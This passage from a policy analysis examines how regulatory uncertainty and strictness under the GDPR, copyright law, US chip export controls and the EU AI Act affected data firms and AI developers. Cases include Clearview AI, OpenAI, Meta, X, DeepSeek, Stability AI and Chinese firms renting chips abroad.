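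By the end of 2018, regulators had fined no one in the industry, and vendor use and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels, although some categories, including advertising, were still more concentrated than before. Lack of enforcement may explain part of the rebound, but websites had already been adding vendors for years. Johnson and colleagues also examined two later events: the advertising industry's new consent framework in autumn 2020 and a French enforcement deadline in spring 2021. Both probably clarified what firms should do and made regulators more likely to punish those that did not. Sites again dropped vendors, and concentration rose. If confusion about the law had been Google's main advantage, clearer expectations should have helped its smaller rivals.

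Google and Facebook gained because they were large, and there is little sign that they were more careful than the vendors they displaced. Two months before the GDPR took effect, newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. France later fined both companies over cookies. But nobody has compared how careful the two companies were with how careful the many small advertising firms that lost business were, and some of those firms may have been worse.

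### Investors who stayed away

The study of venture capital has a better comparison group. Jia, Jin and Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared investment in EU and US technology start-ups before and after the law. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), they used data from January 2014 to April 2019 and found that the monthly number of deals in the EU fell by 26% relative to the United States. The fall was about 31% for start-ups that relied heavily on data. The effect was much smaller between the law's adoption in 2016 and May 2018, when it became enforceable.

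They named two possible reasons, compliance costs and uncertainty about what regulators would accept. Their follow-up work gives a way to distinguish the two. Compliance costs a start-up the same amount whether its investors live in Paris or California, but an investor in Paris probably knows more about how the French regulator behaves. If uncertainty matters, distant investors should pull back more than nearby ones.

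Jia, Jin and Wagman report that, relative to the United States, deals with investors from outside the EU fell by 22%, those with investors from another EU country by 16%, and those with investors from the start-up's own country by 12%. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) compared industries that depend more and less on data, on both sides of the Atlantic. In the European industries most exposed to the GDPR, funding rounds with American investors but no European ones fell by 19% relative to the others.

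This is the best evidence in the GDPR studies that uncertainty changed behaviour, but it is not conclusive because, as Jia and colleagues point out, local investors may also have had fewer good opportunities elsewhere. The studies also do not measure how carefully the start-ups handled data. The main losers were young companies that needed money, and a start-up planning strong privacy protections could lose its American investor as easily as a start-up that was careless with data.

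### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them, mainly to police forces. noyb, a privacy organisation led by Schrems, says that Clearview claims to hold more than 60 billion photos. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece, the Netherlands and the UK have all fined it. In September 2024 the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million, banned the use of Clearview in the Netherlands, and warned that its customers there could face fines too.

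Clearview's European fines total about €100 million, according to PPC Land. The company has not paid them, and CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* reports that it appealed only in the UK. Because Clearview has no office in the EU, regulators have little to seize. In October 2025, noyb therefore filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who could find a prosecutor harder to ignore if they want to travel to Europe.

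In Britain the law's scope was in doubt. The Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022, but a tribunal ruled in 2023 that he had no jurisdiction because Clearview was serving foreign governments. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025. It held that Clearview's work related to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that having foreign police as customers did not exempt it from British law, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The tribunal sent the case back for a decision on the fine.

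Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal began a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026. The judges must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign states exempts it (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview has more at stake than the fine because, it argues, an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

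Clearview has benefited mainly from weak enforcement in the EU, where it has ignored clear rulings. It does resemble the bold, careless firm that people fear will benefit when others hold back. In 2020 an intruder stole its customer list, and a badly configured server exposed its source code. Google, by contrast, had built a facial recognition tool and withheld it, as its executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, said in 2011. But Schmidt was worried about misuse, not unclear law, and the GDPR did not take effect until seven years later.

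Clearview says it has no customers in the EU, where regulators can easily reach the police forces and companies that might buy its product. The GDPR has therefore done more to keep Clearview's product out of Europe than to keep Europeans' faces out of its database. A foreign AI developer could be in much the same position if it trained a model on Europeans' data and sold it only outside Europe.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

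At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It said OpenAI had shown no legal basis for collecting personal data to train ChatGPT and did not check users' ages. It also cited a recent fault that had exposed some users' conversations and payment details. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so the GDPR's one-stop shop did not apply and Italy could act alone.

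OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding clearer privacy information, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. These changes did not settle whether the training had been legal. In December 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

By then OpenAI had made an Irish subsidiary responsible for its European users' data, and the Garante passed any continuing violations on to the Irish regulator. Having one lead regulator instead of one in every EU country made OpenAI's position more predictable. OpenAI may also have hoped that the Irish regulator would be more lenient. Either way, the move brought it within the EU's reach, and a developer trying to avoid European law would have had no reason to make it.

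### Meta waits and X goes ahead

In 2024 Meta and X both planned to train models on their European users' public posts without asking for consent. Meta announced that it would start on 26 June, relying on legitimate interest. It paused the plan on 14 June, after noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries and the Irish regulator asked Meta to wait.

In May, X had already begun using European posts to train the chatbot Grok. Many users found out only in July, when they noticed a setting that X had switched on by default. In August the Irish regulator took X to court, using an urgent power for the first time. X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August, and later made that promise permanent.

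The Irish regulator took only weeks to halt both companies, although it has taken years to collect its fines. Meta had announced its plan and got no data for almost a year, whereas X had three months to train on the posts. X's promise also left open what should happen to a model already trained on them.

The Irish regulator put this question, among others, to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. In a December 2024 opinion, the Board said that legitimate interest can justify training an AI model if the data is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh the developer's purpose. It also said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that illegal training can make later use of the model illegal too. The opinion reduced the uncertainty but did not remove it, because national regulators still have to judge each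 case.

Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead with the training, and began on 27 May. It had given users more notice, made it easier to object and strengthened its protections for personal data. The Irish regulator did not object, and a German court refused to stop the training.

This is close to the test proposed at the start, because authorities clarified a rule and a firm that had held back then returned. It suggests that uncertainty was part of the reason Meta paused. However, the Board had also rejected the strictest reading of the law, which would have required Meta to get every user's consent. Meta may have returned partly because the rule was less demanding than it had feared, as well as because it was clearer.

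### DeepSeek says the law does not apply

In January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. This was hard to believe, because Italians had been downloading its app that week. The Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But DeepSeek had published its model's weights, which anyone in Italy could still download.

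OpenAI complied, Meta paused, X stopped only when the regulator took it to court, and DeepSeek denied that the regulator had any authority. Their safety grades follow roughly but not exactly the same order. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, gave OpenAI a C for safety, Meta and X's sister company xAI a D each, and DeepSeek an F. Researchers had also found one of DeepSeek's databases, containing users' chats, open to anyone on the internet. But Meta got the same grade as xAI, even though it was much more cautious than X about European privacy law.

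### The four questions

The uncertainty under the GDPR was mostly about the standard: which uses of data regulators would accept as a legitimate interest, and what counted as consent. Enforcement was also unpredictable at first, but it later became predictably slow. Clearview and DeepSeek disputed whether the law applied to them, though only Clearview's argument, in Britain, had much merit.

Few firms moved to another country. Some app developers gave up, investors put their money elsewhere, and websites changed suppliers. Google and Facebook gained market share, at least for a time. X gained three months of training data that Meta didn't have, but this probably did not change which company led in AI, since European posts are a small part of such models' training data. Meta released its Llama 4 models while its plan to train on those posts was still on hold.

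There is no general sign that the firms that gained were less careful. Intrusive apps left sooner than others, and the biggest vendors gained mainly because of their size. The exceptions are X, which got its data by not waiting, and Clearview, which kept a business Google had declined to enter.

The GDPR's strictness and the cost of compliance explain most of the losses among apps and websites. Uncertainty about the law probably mattered more to foreign investors and to Meta, whose pause lasted less than a year. It did not hold back Clearview or DeepSeek, and a clearer GDPR would have done little to make them comply.

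## Training models abroad under unclear copyright and chip rules

Processing Europeans' data abroad does not exempt a company from the GDPR. Copyright law and American chip controls depend much more on location. British copyright law covers copying that happens in Britain. Until November 2026, American chip controls covered where a chip went and who received it, but not who rented it remotely. In both cases, a developer could change which rules applied to a training run by choosing where to train.

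### What can move and what cannot

A training run turns a large dataset into weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Both the data and the weights are easy to transport. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Asia Times recounts a Wall Street Journal report from June 2025 about four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data centre. Staff often don't need to travel, because they can control a run over the internet.

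Chips, electricity supplies and capital are much harder to move. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion in 2026. A company cannot move a cluster it has built when the law changes, but if it rents one, it can sign its next contract in another country.

Some Chinese developers train models abroad, and others train at home. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a Financial Times report from November 2025, describes how Alibaba and ByteDance rented data centres in South-East Asia to train their latest models. DeepSeek, which had bought many Nvidia chips before the United States banned their export, trained in China. The law also bars Chinese technology companies from taking private data out of the country, so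 when they adapt a model using a client's data, they have to do it in China.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the London company Stability AI in 2023 over Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. Getty said Stability had trained the model on millions of Getty's photographs without permission. But Stability had rented its computers from Amazon in the United States, and Getty could not show that any of the training took place in Britain. Getty dropped the training claim near the end of the trial in June 2025.

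Getty's remaining copyright claim was that the finished model, Stable Diffusion, was an "infringing copy". British law forbids importing or dealing in such copies, which can include articles made abroad if making them in Britain would have infringed copyright. In November 2025 the High Court judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an article could be intangible, like a file of weights. But she ruled that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work, and found that Stable Diffusion's weights never had.

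In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy without ever containing the works used to train it. If it can, training abroad would not protect a developer that later offered the model in Britain.

A week after the London judgment, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of well-known German songs and therefore did contain copies of them. The courts considered different models and evidence, so their findings do not necessarily conflict. But a developer that trains in one country and sells in several cannot be sure whether its weights will create a copyright problem in each market.

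Because Getty dropped the training claim, the court never decided whether Stability could lawfully have trained the model in Britain. Stability probably would have needed a licence, because Britain's exception for text and data mining (copying works so that a computer can analyse them) covers only non-commercial research. British law is therefore more strict than unclear for commercial developers.

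### Why Britain left its law unchanged

In a consultation that began in December 2024, the British government's preferred option was to relax copyright law by letting developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless the copyright owner opted out. Most of the 11,520 responses came from copyright owners and the creative industries, and most respondents rejected the proposal. Many creators thought that it would devalue their work and that opting out would be impractical. Some AI developers and researchers objected that it would not make Britain competitive because it would still be more restrictive than other countries' rules.

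In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the UK government abandoned the proposal without replacing it. It found no consensus and had little evidence that a new exception would bring much investment in AI development to Britain. It also wanted to see how lawsuits abroad and the growing market for licences would develop.

The British government wrote that developers will often train models where copyright law is most flexible. It named the United States, the EU and Japan as places where training without a licence is lawful under certain conditions, or where people argue that it is. It expected this flexibility to encourage development there, but said other factors also matter. Some respondents wanted British copyright law to cover models trained overseas. The government promised only to keep monitoring developments and court decisions abroad.

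Because the government waited, developers are unsure what British law will eventually be. But a developer choosing where to train this year's model can predict fairly well how the current law would apply, and that law is unfavourable.

### Exceptions in Japan, Singapore and the EU

Japan has one of the broadest copyright exceptions. Since 2019 it has allowed anyone, including businesses, to copy works for data analysis as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the works themselves. The exception does not apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner, which leaves some doubt about uses such as training a model to imitate one artist.

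Singapore passed a similar exception in 2021. It lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for "computational data analysis", including for commercial purposes. A contract cannot remove this right. A developer that downloads pirated books would not normally qualify, because it lacks lawful access to them.

The EU allows commercial data mining unless the copyright owner has opted out. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including those opt-outs. According to a recital in the Act's introduction, which explains its purpose, this duty is meant to apply wherever the training takes place.

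The EU's approach makes copyright rules depend less on where copying happens and work more like a condition for selling in Europe. If it works, a developer that wants European customers gains little by training in a more permissive country. But recitals do not create obligations by themselves, so lawyers can still argue about whether a developer must honour a European opt-out when it copies a book in California, where American law may allow the copying.

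### Did copyright law make anyone move?

Most leading AI developers are American companies that train mainly in the United States, where copyright law on training is unsettled. If that uncertainty were driving training abroad, Japan and Singapore should be attracting it, because their statutes most clearly allow commercial training. American courts decide case by case whether copying is "fair use". In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta in separate lawsuits over training on books, but the judge in Meta's case warned that such training would be illegal in many circumstances. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books it had downloaded.

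No leading American developer is known to have moved its main training runs to Japan or Singapore in response to these lawsuits. One reason is the cost of moving, since the companies have invested so much in American clusters. They may also expect to win in court, or be able to pay if they lose. Moving the next run also would not protect them from claims about works they have already copied.

Stability trained outside Britain, on computers rented from an American company that had many suitable chips. There is no sign that it chose the United States to avoid British copyright law, and British developers have had other reasons to train abroad, including the high price of electricity. British law may well have discouraged some companies from building training clusters in Britain, though the government's own report found limited evidence of this. Any such effect would come from the law's strictness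 rather than uncertainty about it.

Stability was careless about some of its training data in a way that mattered for safety, but this had nothing to do with where it trained, since it could have made the same mistake in London. In 2023, Stanford researchers found that the public dataset used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion included links to images of child sexual abuse.

### How chip controls left renting open

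Chinese developers had a much stronger reason to train abroad. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. From November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to supply such chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated, so Alibaba could not avoid the export controls by ordering chips for its own data centre in Malaysia.

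A Chinese developer could still use chips that someone else owned. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Malaysian company could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese developer.

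The Biden administration tried to restrict this in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with many exceptions. Companies from the United States and 18 allies would have kept fairly easy access. China and other countries under an American arms embargo would have stayed cut off. Most other countries, including Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, would have faced limits on how many chips they could import.

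The default limit for each of these countries was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) through 2027. TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equalled roughly 50,000 H100s. Data-centre companies that met strict security requirements could have had more. But BIS set the allowances for approved companies from outside the allied group so that their clusters would stay about a year behind the size needed for the most advanced models.

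Under the Diffusion Rule, many chip buyers in allied countries would have had to certify that they would not rent a company from outside the allied group enough computing power to train a frontier-scale closed model. A Chinese company could still have rented a smaller amount.

### Eighteen months without a replacement

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security promised a replacement but gave no date. The replacement came in November 2026. Remote access, which no American rule in force had ever closed, therefore stayed open for another eighteen months.

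On the day of the announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security also issued the *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The bureau warned that a data centre might need a licence to train a model for a Chinese company if it knew the model was for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It added that it could put a foreign company that supported such training on the Entity List, which restricts access to American technology, even if the company had broken no rule.

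Most data-centre operators could not easily tell what a customer would do with a general-purpose model, but those renting out chips seem to have felt confident. One operator in Singapore told the Financial Times that Chinese companies' training there was "all legally compliant". People with knowledge of the business said such training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The increase followed a clear new restriction and began before the government withdrew the Diffusion Rule.

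Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Indonesia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips. Many Chinese customers in South-East Asia signed rental contracts for five to seven years. Tan describes these rentals as "perfectly legal", even when the data centre was in the United States.

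American policy on selling chips to China then became less strict. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain exports with case-by-case review. But the Chinese government asked its technology companies to consider Chinese chips first. According to Asia Times, many of them kept looking for Nvidia chips overseas. By then they were responding to pressure from their own government as well as to American law.

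The most obvious confusion was about chips that data centres bought for Chinese-owned companies, not chips they rented out. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for these companies to a different part of the regulations. When the government stopped enforcing the rule, some exporters asked whether the 2023 requirement still applied, which *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) describes as industry confusion.

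The Bureau of Industry and Security took a year to clarify the rule, and did so without relaxing it. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, but did not require legitimate data centres to stop using chips they already had. The government changed the rules again less than six months later, which left little time to see whether companies behaved differently.

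### The November 2026 rule

The government released the new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers computing power provided to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is. These countries include China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. The main requirements for data centres and chip exporters are:

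| Who the rule covers | What they need | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to these companies | A licence | From 19 November 2026 |
| Data centres that already provided that much computing power to them | A licence to continue | By 17 February 2027 |
| Anyone exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | A licence, unless the recipient has an American headquarters or parent and the exporter files reports | From 19 November 2026 |

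A data centre also needs a licence if it acquires its chips for another purpose and later rents that much computing power to a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that data centres linked into one system count together, so a company may not stay below the threshold by spreading a run over several sites. The bureau will judge applications case by case. It exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

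The threshold is low compared with the size of a frontier training run. Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s. Tan considered INF Tech's 2,300 chips enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train one from scratch, yet they are about seven times the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 chips are about 45 times the threshold.

Some of the rule could still change, as the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. Data centres also do not yet know how readily the bureau will grant licences. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not the bureau that has to administer it. Morrison Foerster adds that the government made contestable claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements with Chinese customers. Companies that thought they were using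 an obvious gap in the rules may now have to defend those arrangements.

Tan warned in May that restricting foreign data centres alone might encourage Chinese companies to rent computing power from American ones, where the bureau has limited powers because no chip leaves the country. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to rentals from both. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the House has passed the bill but the Senate has yet to approve it.

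Chinese companies expect the new rule to hurt them. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as saying that everyone in China would have less advanced computing power and that Tencent's next models would probably take longer to train. Alibaba said the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had estimated in October that chips rented overseas could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

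### A gap, a ban or doubt?

The Chinese companies were avoiding a clear ban by using a gap that they understood well. Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-centre company GDS, told Asia Times that the American rules were "pretty nebulous", but he explained exactly what they allowed. A company could not import the chips into China, but it could send its data abroad, train a model there and bring the model home. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, similarly called remote access a loophole that China had exploited "for years" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

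Future law was much harder to predict. Companies knew that Congress was considering a bill and that the bureau had promised a new rule, but not when either would arrive or what it would cover. This might have deterred a cautious company from signing a seven-year contract, but some of China's largest technology companies went ahead. They may have misjudged the risk or decided that even a year or two with better chips was worth the money.

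Uncertainty could have had a stronger effect on the data centres. After the bureau's warning in May 2025, an operator risked losing access to American technology if it rented chips to the wrong customer, even if it broke no rule. A cautious operator might have turned Chinese customers away and left them to less cautious operators, as in the entry model described earlier. No good public evidence shows how many operators turned customers away.

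Some operators may have gone further and broken the law. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. That would have violated the export ban, because the gap in the rules covered only remote access.

### Did training abroad change safety practice?

There is no public evidence that Alibaba or ByteDance tested their models differently because they trained them in South-East Asia. A developer that rents chips in Malaysia can use the same staff, methods and tests as it would at home. Chinese rules still apply if it offers the model to the public in China, because they cover the service, wherever the model was trained. But these rules deal heavily with political content, so they are only a partial check on dangerous capabilities.

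Companies that trained abroad did not receive clearly different safety grades from those that stayed in China. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Alibaba a D− and DeepSeek, which trained in China, a D. Two companies are too few to show a pattern, and the grades depend partly on what companies choose to publish. Still, the grades don't suggest that training abroad attracted unusually careless Chinese developers.

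The gap affected who could compete near the frontier by giving Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent more computing power than they could have obtained at home. Alibaba's low grade suggests that at least one of them had a weaker safety culture than the leading American laboratories. This resembles the outcome that people fear, but the Chinese companies' gain did not come from unclear law holding back careful American developers, who kept training and had easier access to the same chips.

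Offshore training may have mattered more for security. A developer that rents chips has to rely on the data centre's operator to protect its weights from theft. The Diffusion Rule, since withdrawn, would have made many data-centre companies accept security requirements before building large clusters outside the allied countries. The November 2026 rule makes data centres investigate their customers' identity and ownership, but cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run on their chips.

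## Refusals, delays and threats to leave under EU and Californian AI law

Renting computers in the United States can keep a developer's training run out of reach of British copyright law, but not of the EU's AI Act, which applies to any model on the European market. California's law on frontier AI also applies regardless of where a company has its headquarters. A developer that dislikes these laws can still refuse to cooperate, keep a product out of the market, or threaten to leave in the hope of changing them.

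Threats to leave are a poor guide to what companies will do. In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London that the company would try to comply but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. It has since opened offices in several European countries.

### The AI Act's duties and the Code of Practice

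The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests*, every developer must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from intruders. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, which includes all frontier models.

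These duties leave a lot open, such as how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission, came out in July 2025 and fills in the details in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

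The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright chapter an overreach and said other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

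Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the Act (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025)). The second complaint is about strictness. The first is harder to understand, because if Meta had signed, it would have known which measures the Commission was likely to accept. Without the Code, Meta has to devise its own way to comply and find out later whether the Commission agrees. Kaplan may have meant that the Code itself was badly worded, but a company worried mainly about uncertainty would probably have signed.

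These choices roughly match the Future of Life Institute's safety grades of July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose companies signed in full, got grades between C+ and C−, well above Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. The more careful developers were therefore more willing to accept the regulator's reading of the law. They kept the European market, however, and Meta gained no obvious advantage there by refusing.

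### Models and features that reached Europe late

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, is the fullest record of delays. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Using public sources, GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

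Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection law, especially rules on training with personal data. Models that handled images, sound or video had more trouble than text-only models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but its data covered only the first ten months of the Act's rules for general-purpose AI, before the Commission could enforce them.

Europeans still had some access to the technology during some of the delays. In 2024, Anthropic opened its Claude web app to people in the EU 71 days after its American users got Claude 3 Opus, then ranked as the world's most capable model. European developers could use the model through Anthropic's API from the first day. The public could also use ChatGPT, so OpenAI was more likely to benefit from the delay than any newcomer with a weaker safety culture.

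OpenAI launched an advanced voice mode for ChatGPT in the United States in September 2024 and brought it to the EU about four weeks later. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) connected the delay to ambiguity in the AI Act, which bans some uses of emotion recognition at work and in schools. The ban did not take effect until February 2025. Apple, which is not a frontier developer, took about five months to bring its Apple Intelligence features to European iPhones and blamed the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest technology companies open their products to competitors.

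Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, a larger share than any of the other three. In June 2024, it paused its plan to train on Europeans' posts and postponed its Meta AI assistant in the EU. It released a text-only version there in March 2025.

### Meta's licence for multimodal Llama models

In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama models, which can process images as well as text, in the EU. Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* quotes a spokesperson blaming "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta still planned to release the models in Britain, and ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* notes that British data protection law is similar to the EU's.

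Because Llama is open-weight, Meta could not keep Europeans from downloading copies, so it restricted them through the licence. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* denies people domiciled in the EU, and companies with their principal place of business there, the rights to its multimodal models. Every model Meta published as Llama 4 was multimodal, so EU-based developers got no rights to any of them.

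The restriction does not apply to people who only use a product built on the models. Meta confirms in its guidance for developers that a company based outside the EU may build such a product and sell it to Europeans. A company in Boston could therefore sell a hospital in Lyon a Llama 4 product that a company in Lyon had no right to build.

This arrangement does almost nothing to make the models safer, since Europeans may still encounter them in products from abroad. It seems intended to protect Meta legally, since the company can say that it did not offer the models to anyone in the EU.

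European developers lost the most, but they had alternatives. In September 2024 the French company Mistral published Pixtral, an open-weight model that could read images, and Alibaba had released a similar model weeks earlier. Mistral later signed the whole Code of Practice, but Alibaba did not. Nobody has measured how many developers chose either model because of Meta's licence, so it is unclear from this case whether more or less careful companies gained.

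Meta's position has since softened. In July 2026 it dropped a ban on multimodal access in the EU from the terms for its paid API, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026). The change does not affect the licences for weights Meta has already published. Muse, Meta's AI agent, reached the EU in December, three months after its American launch (StartupCafe's *Meta (Facebook) lansează Muse AI în Uniunea Europeană* (2026)). By then the Commission could fine Meta, which still had not signed the Code.

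### Were the delays a bargaining tactic?

Companies have a motive to exaggerate how much a law hinders them. CEPA, a think tank, reports that many European policymakers believe companies delay launches to make a political point, while the companies say they are just being cautious. In September 2024, two months after announcing that it would withhold the multimodal models, Meta helped organise an open letter from dozens of companies and researchers calling for more certain European AI rules. Consumer advocates reject the complaint. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* quotes Sébastien Pant of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who argued that companies must make their products comply before launching them, and that the law should not adapt to new features.

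Comparing the EU with Britain helps separate uncertainty from strictness. The two have nearly the same data protection law, yet companies delayed or withheld more models in the EU. GovAI attributes this to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to explain how it applied to language models. Slow explanation creates uncertainty, but aggressive enforcement makes a law stricter in practice, and the study cannot show how much each contributed. The comparison also doesn't rule out that companies held back models to put pressure on Brussels, because a company doing that would not have held them back in Britain.

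Delays have become rarer, and GovAI found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. One reason may be clearer guidance from regulators. Another may be that the developers had grown from research groups into large businesses with compliance departments and more reason to sell everywhere. If regulators' guidance was responsible, the delays were at least partly a genuine response to unclear rules, and they lasted only until the rules became clearer.

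John Lidiard, a co-author of the study, says in Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) that policymakers should weigh delayed access when they design AI rules. But GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now limit Europeans' access more than their own regulation does. Some of the strongest models of 2026 went only to selected organisations, and Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported in September that the EU had waited three months for one of them.

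### The Digital Omnibus and the first enforcement

The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, made the timetable of EU law harder to predict, although less so for frontier developers than for others. Its main delays concerned the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission proposed to postpone these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It did not propose a similar delay to the main duties for general-purpose models. Markeviciute reported that in July 2026 the European Parliament was still considering another part of the package, which would make data protection law easier to apply to AI training.

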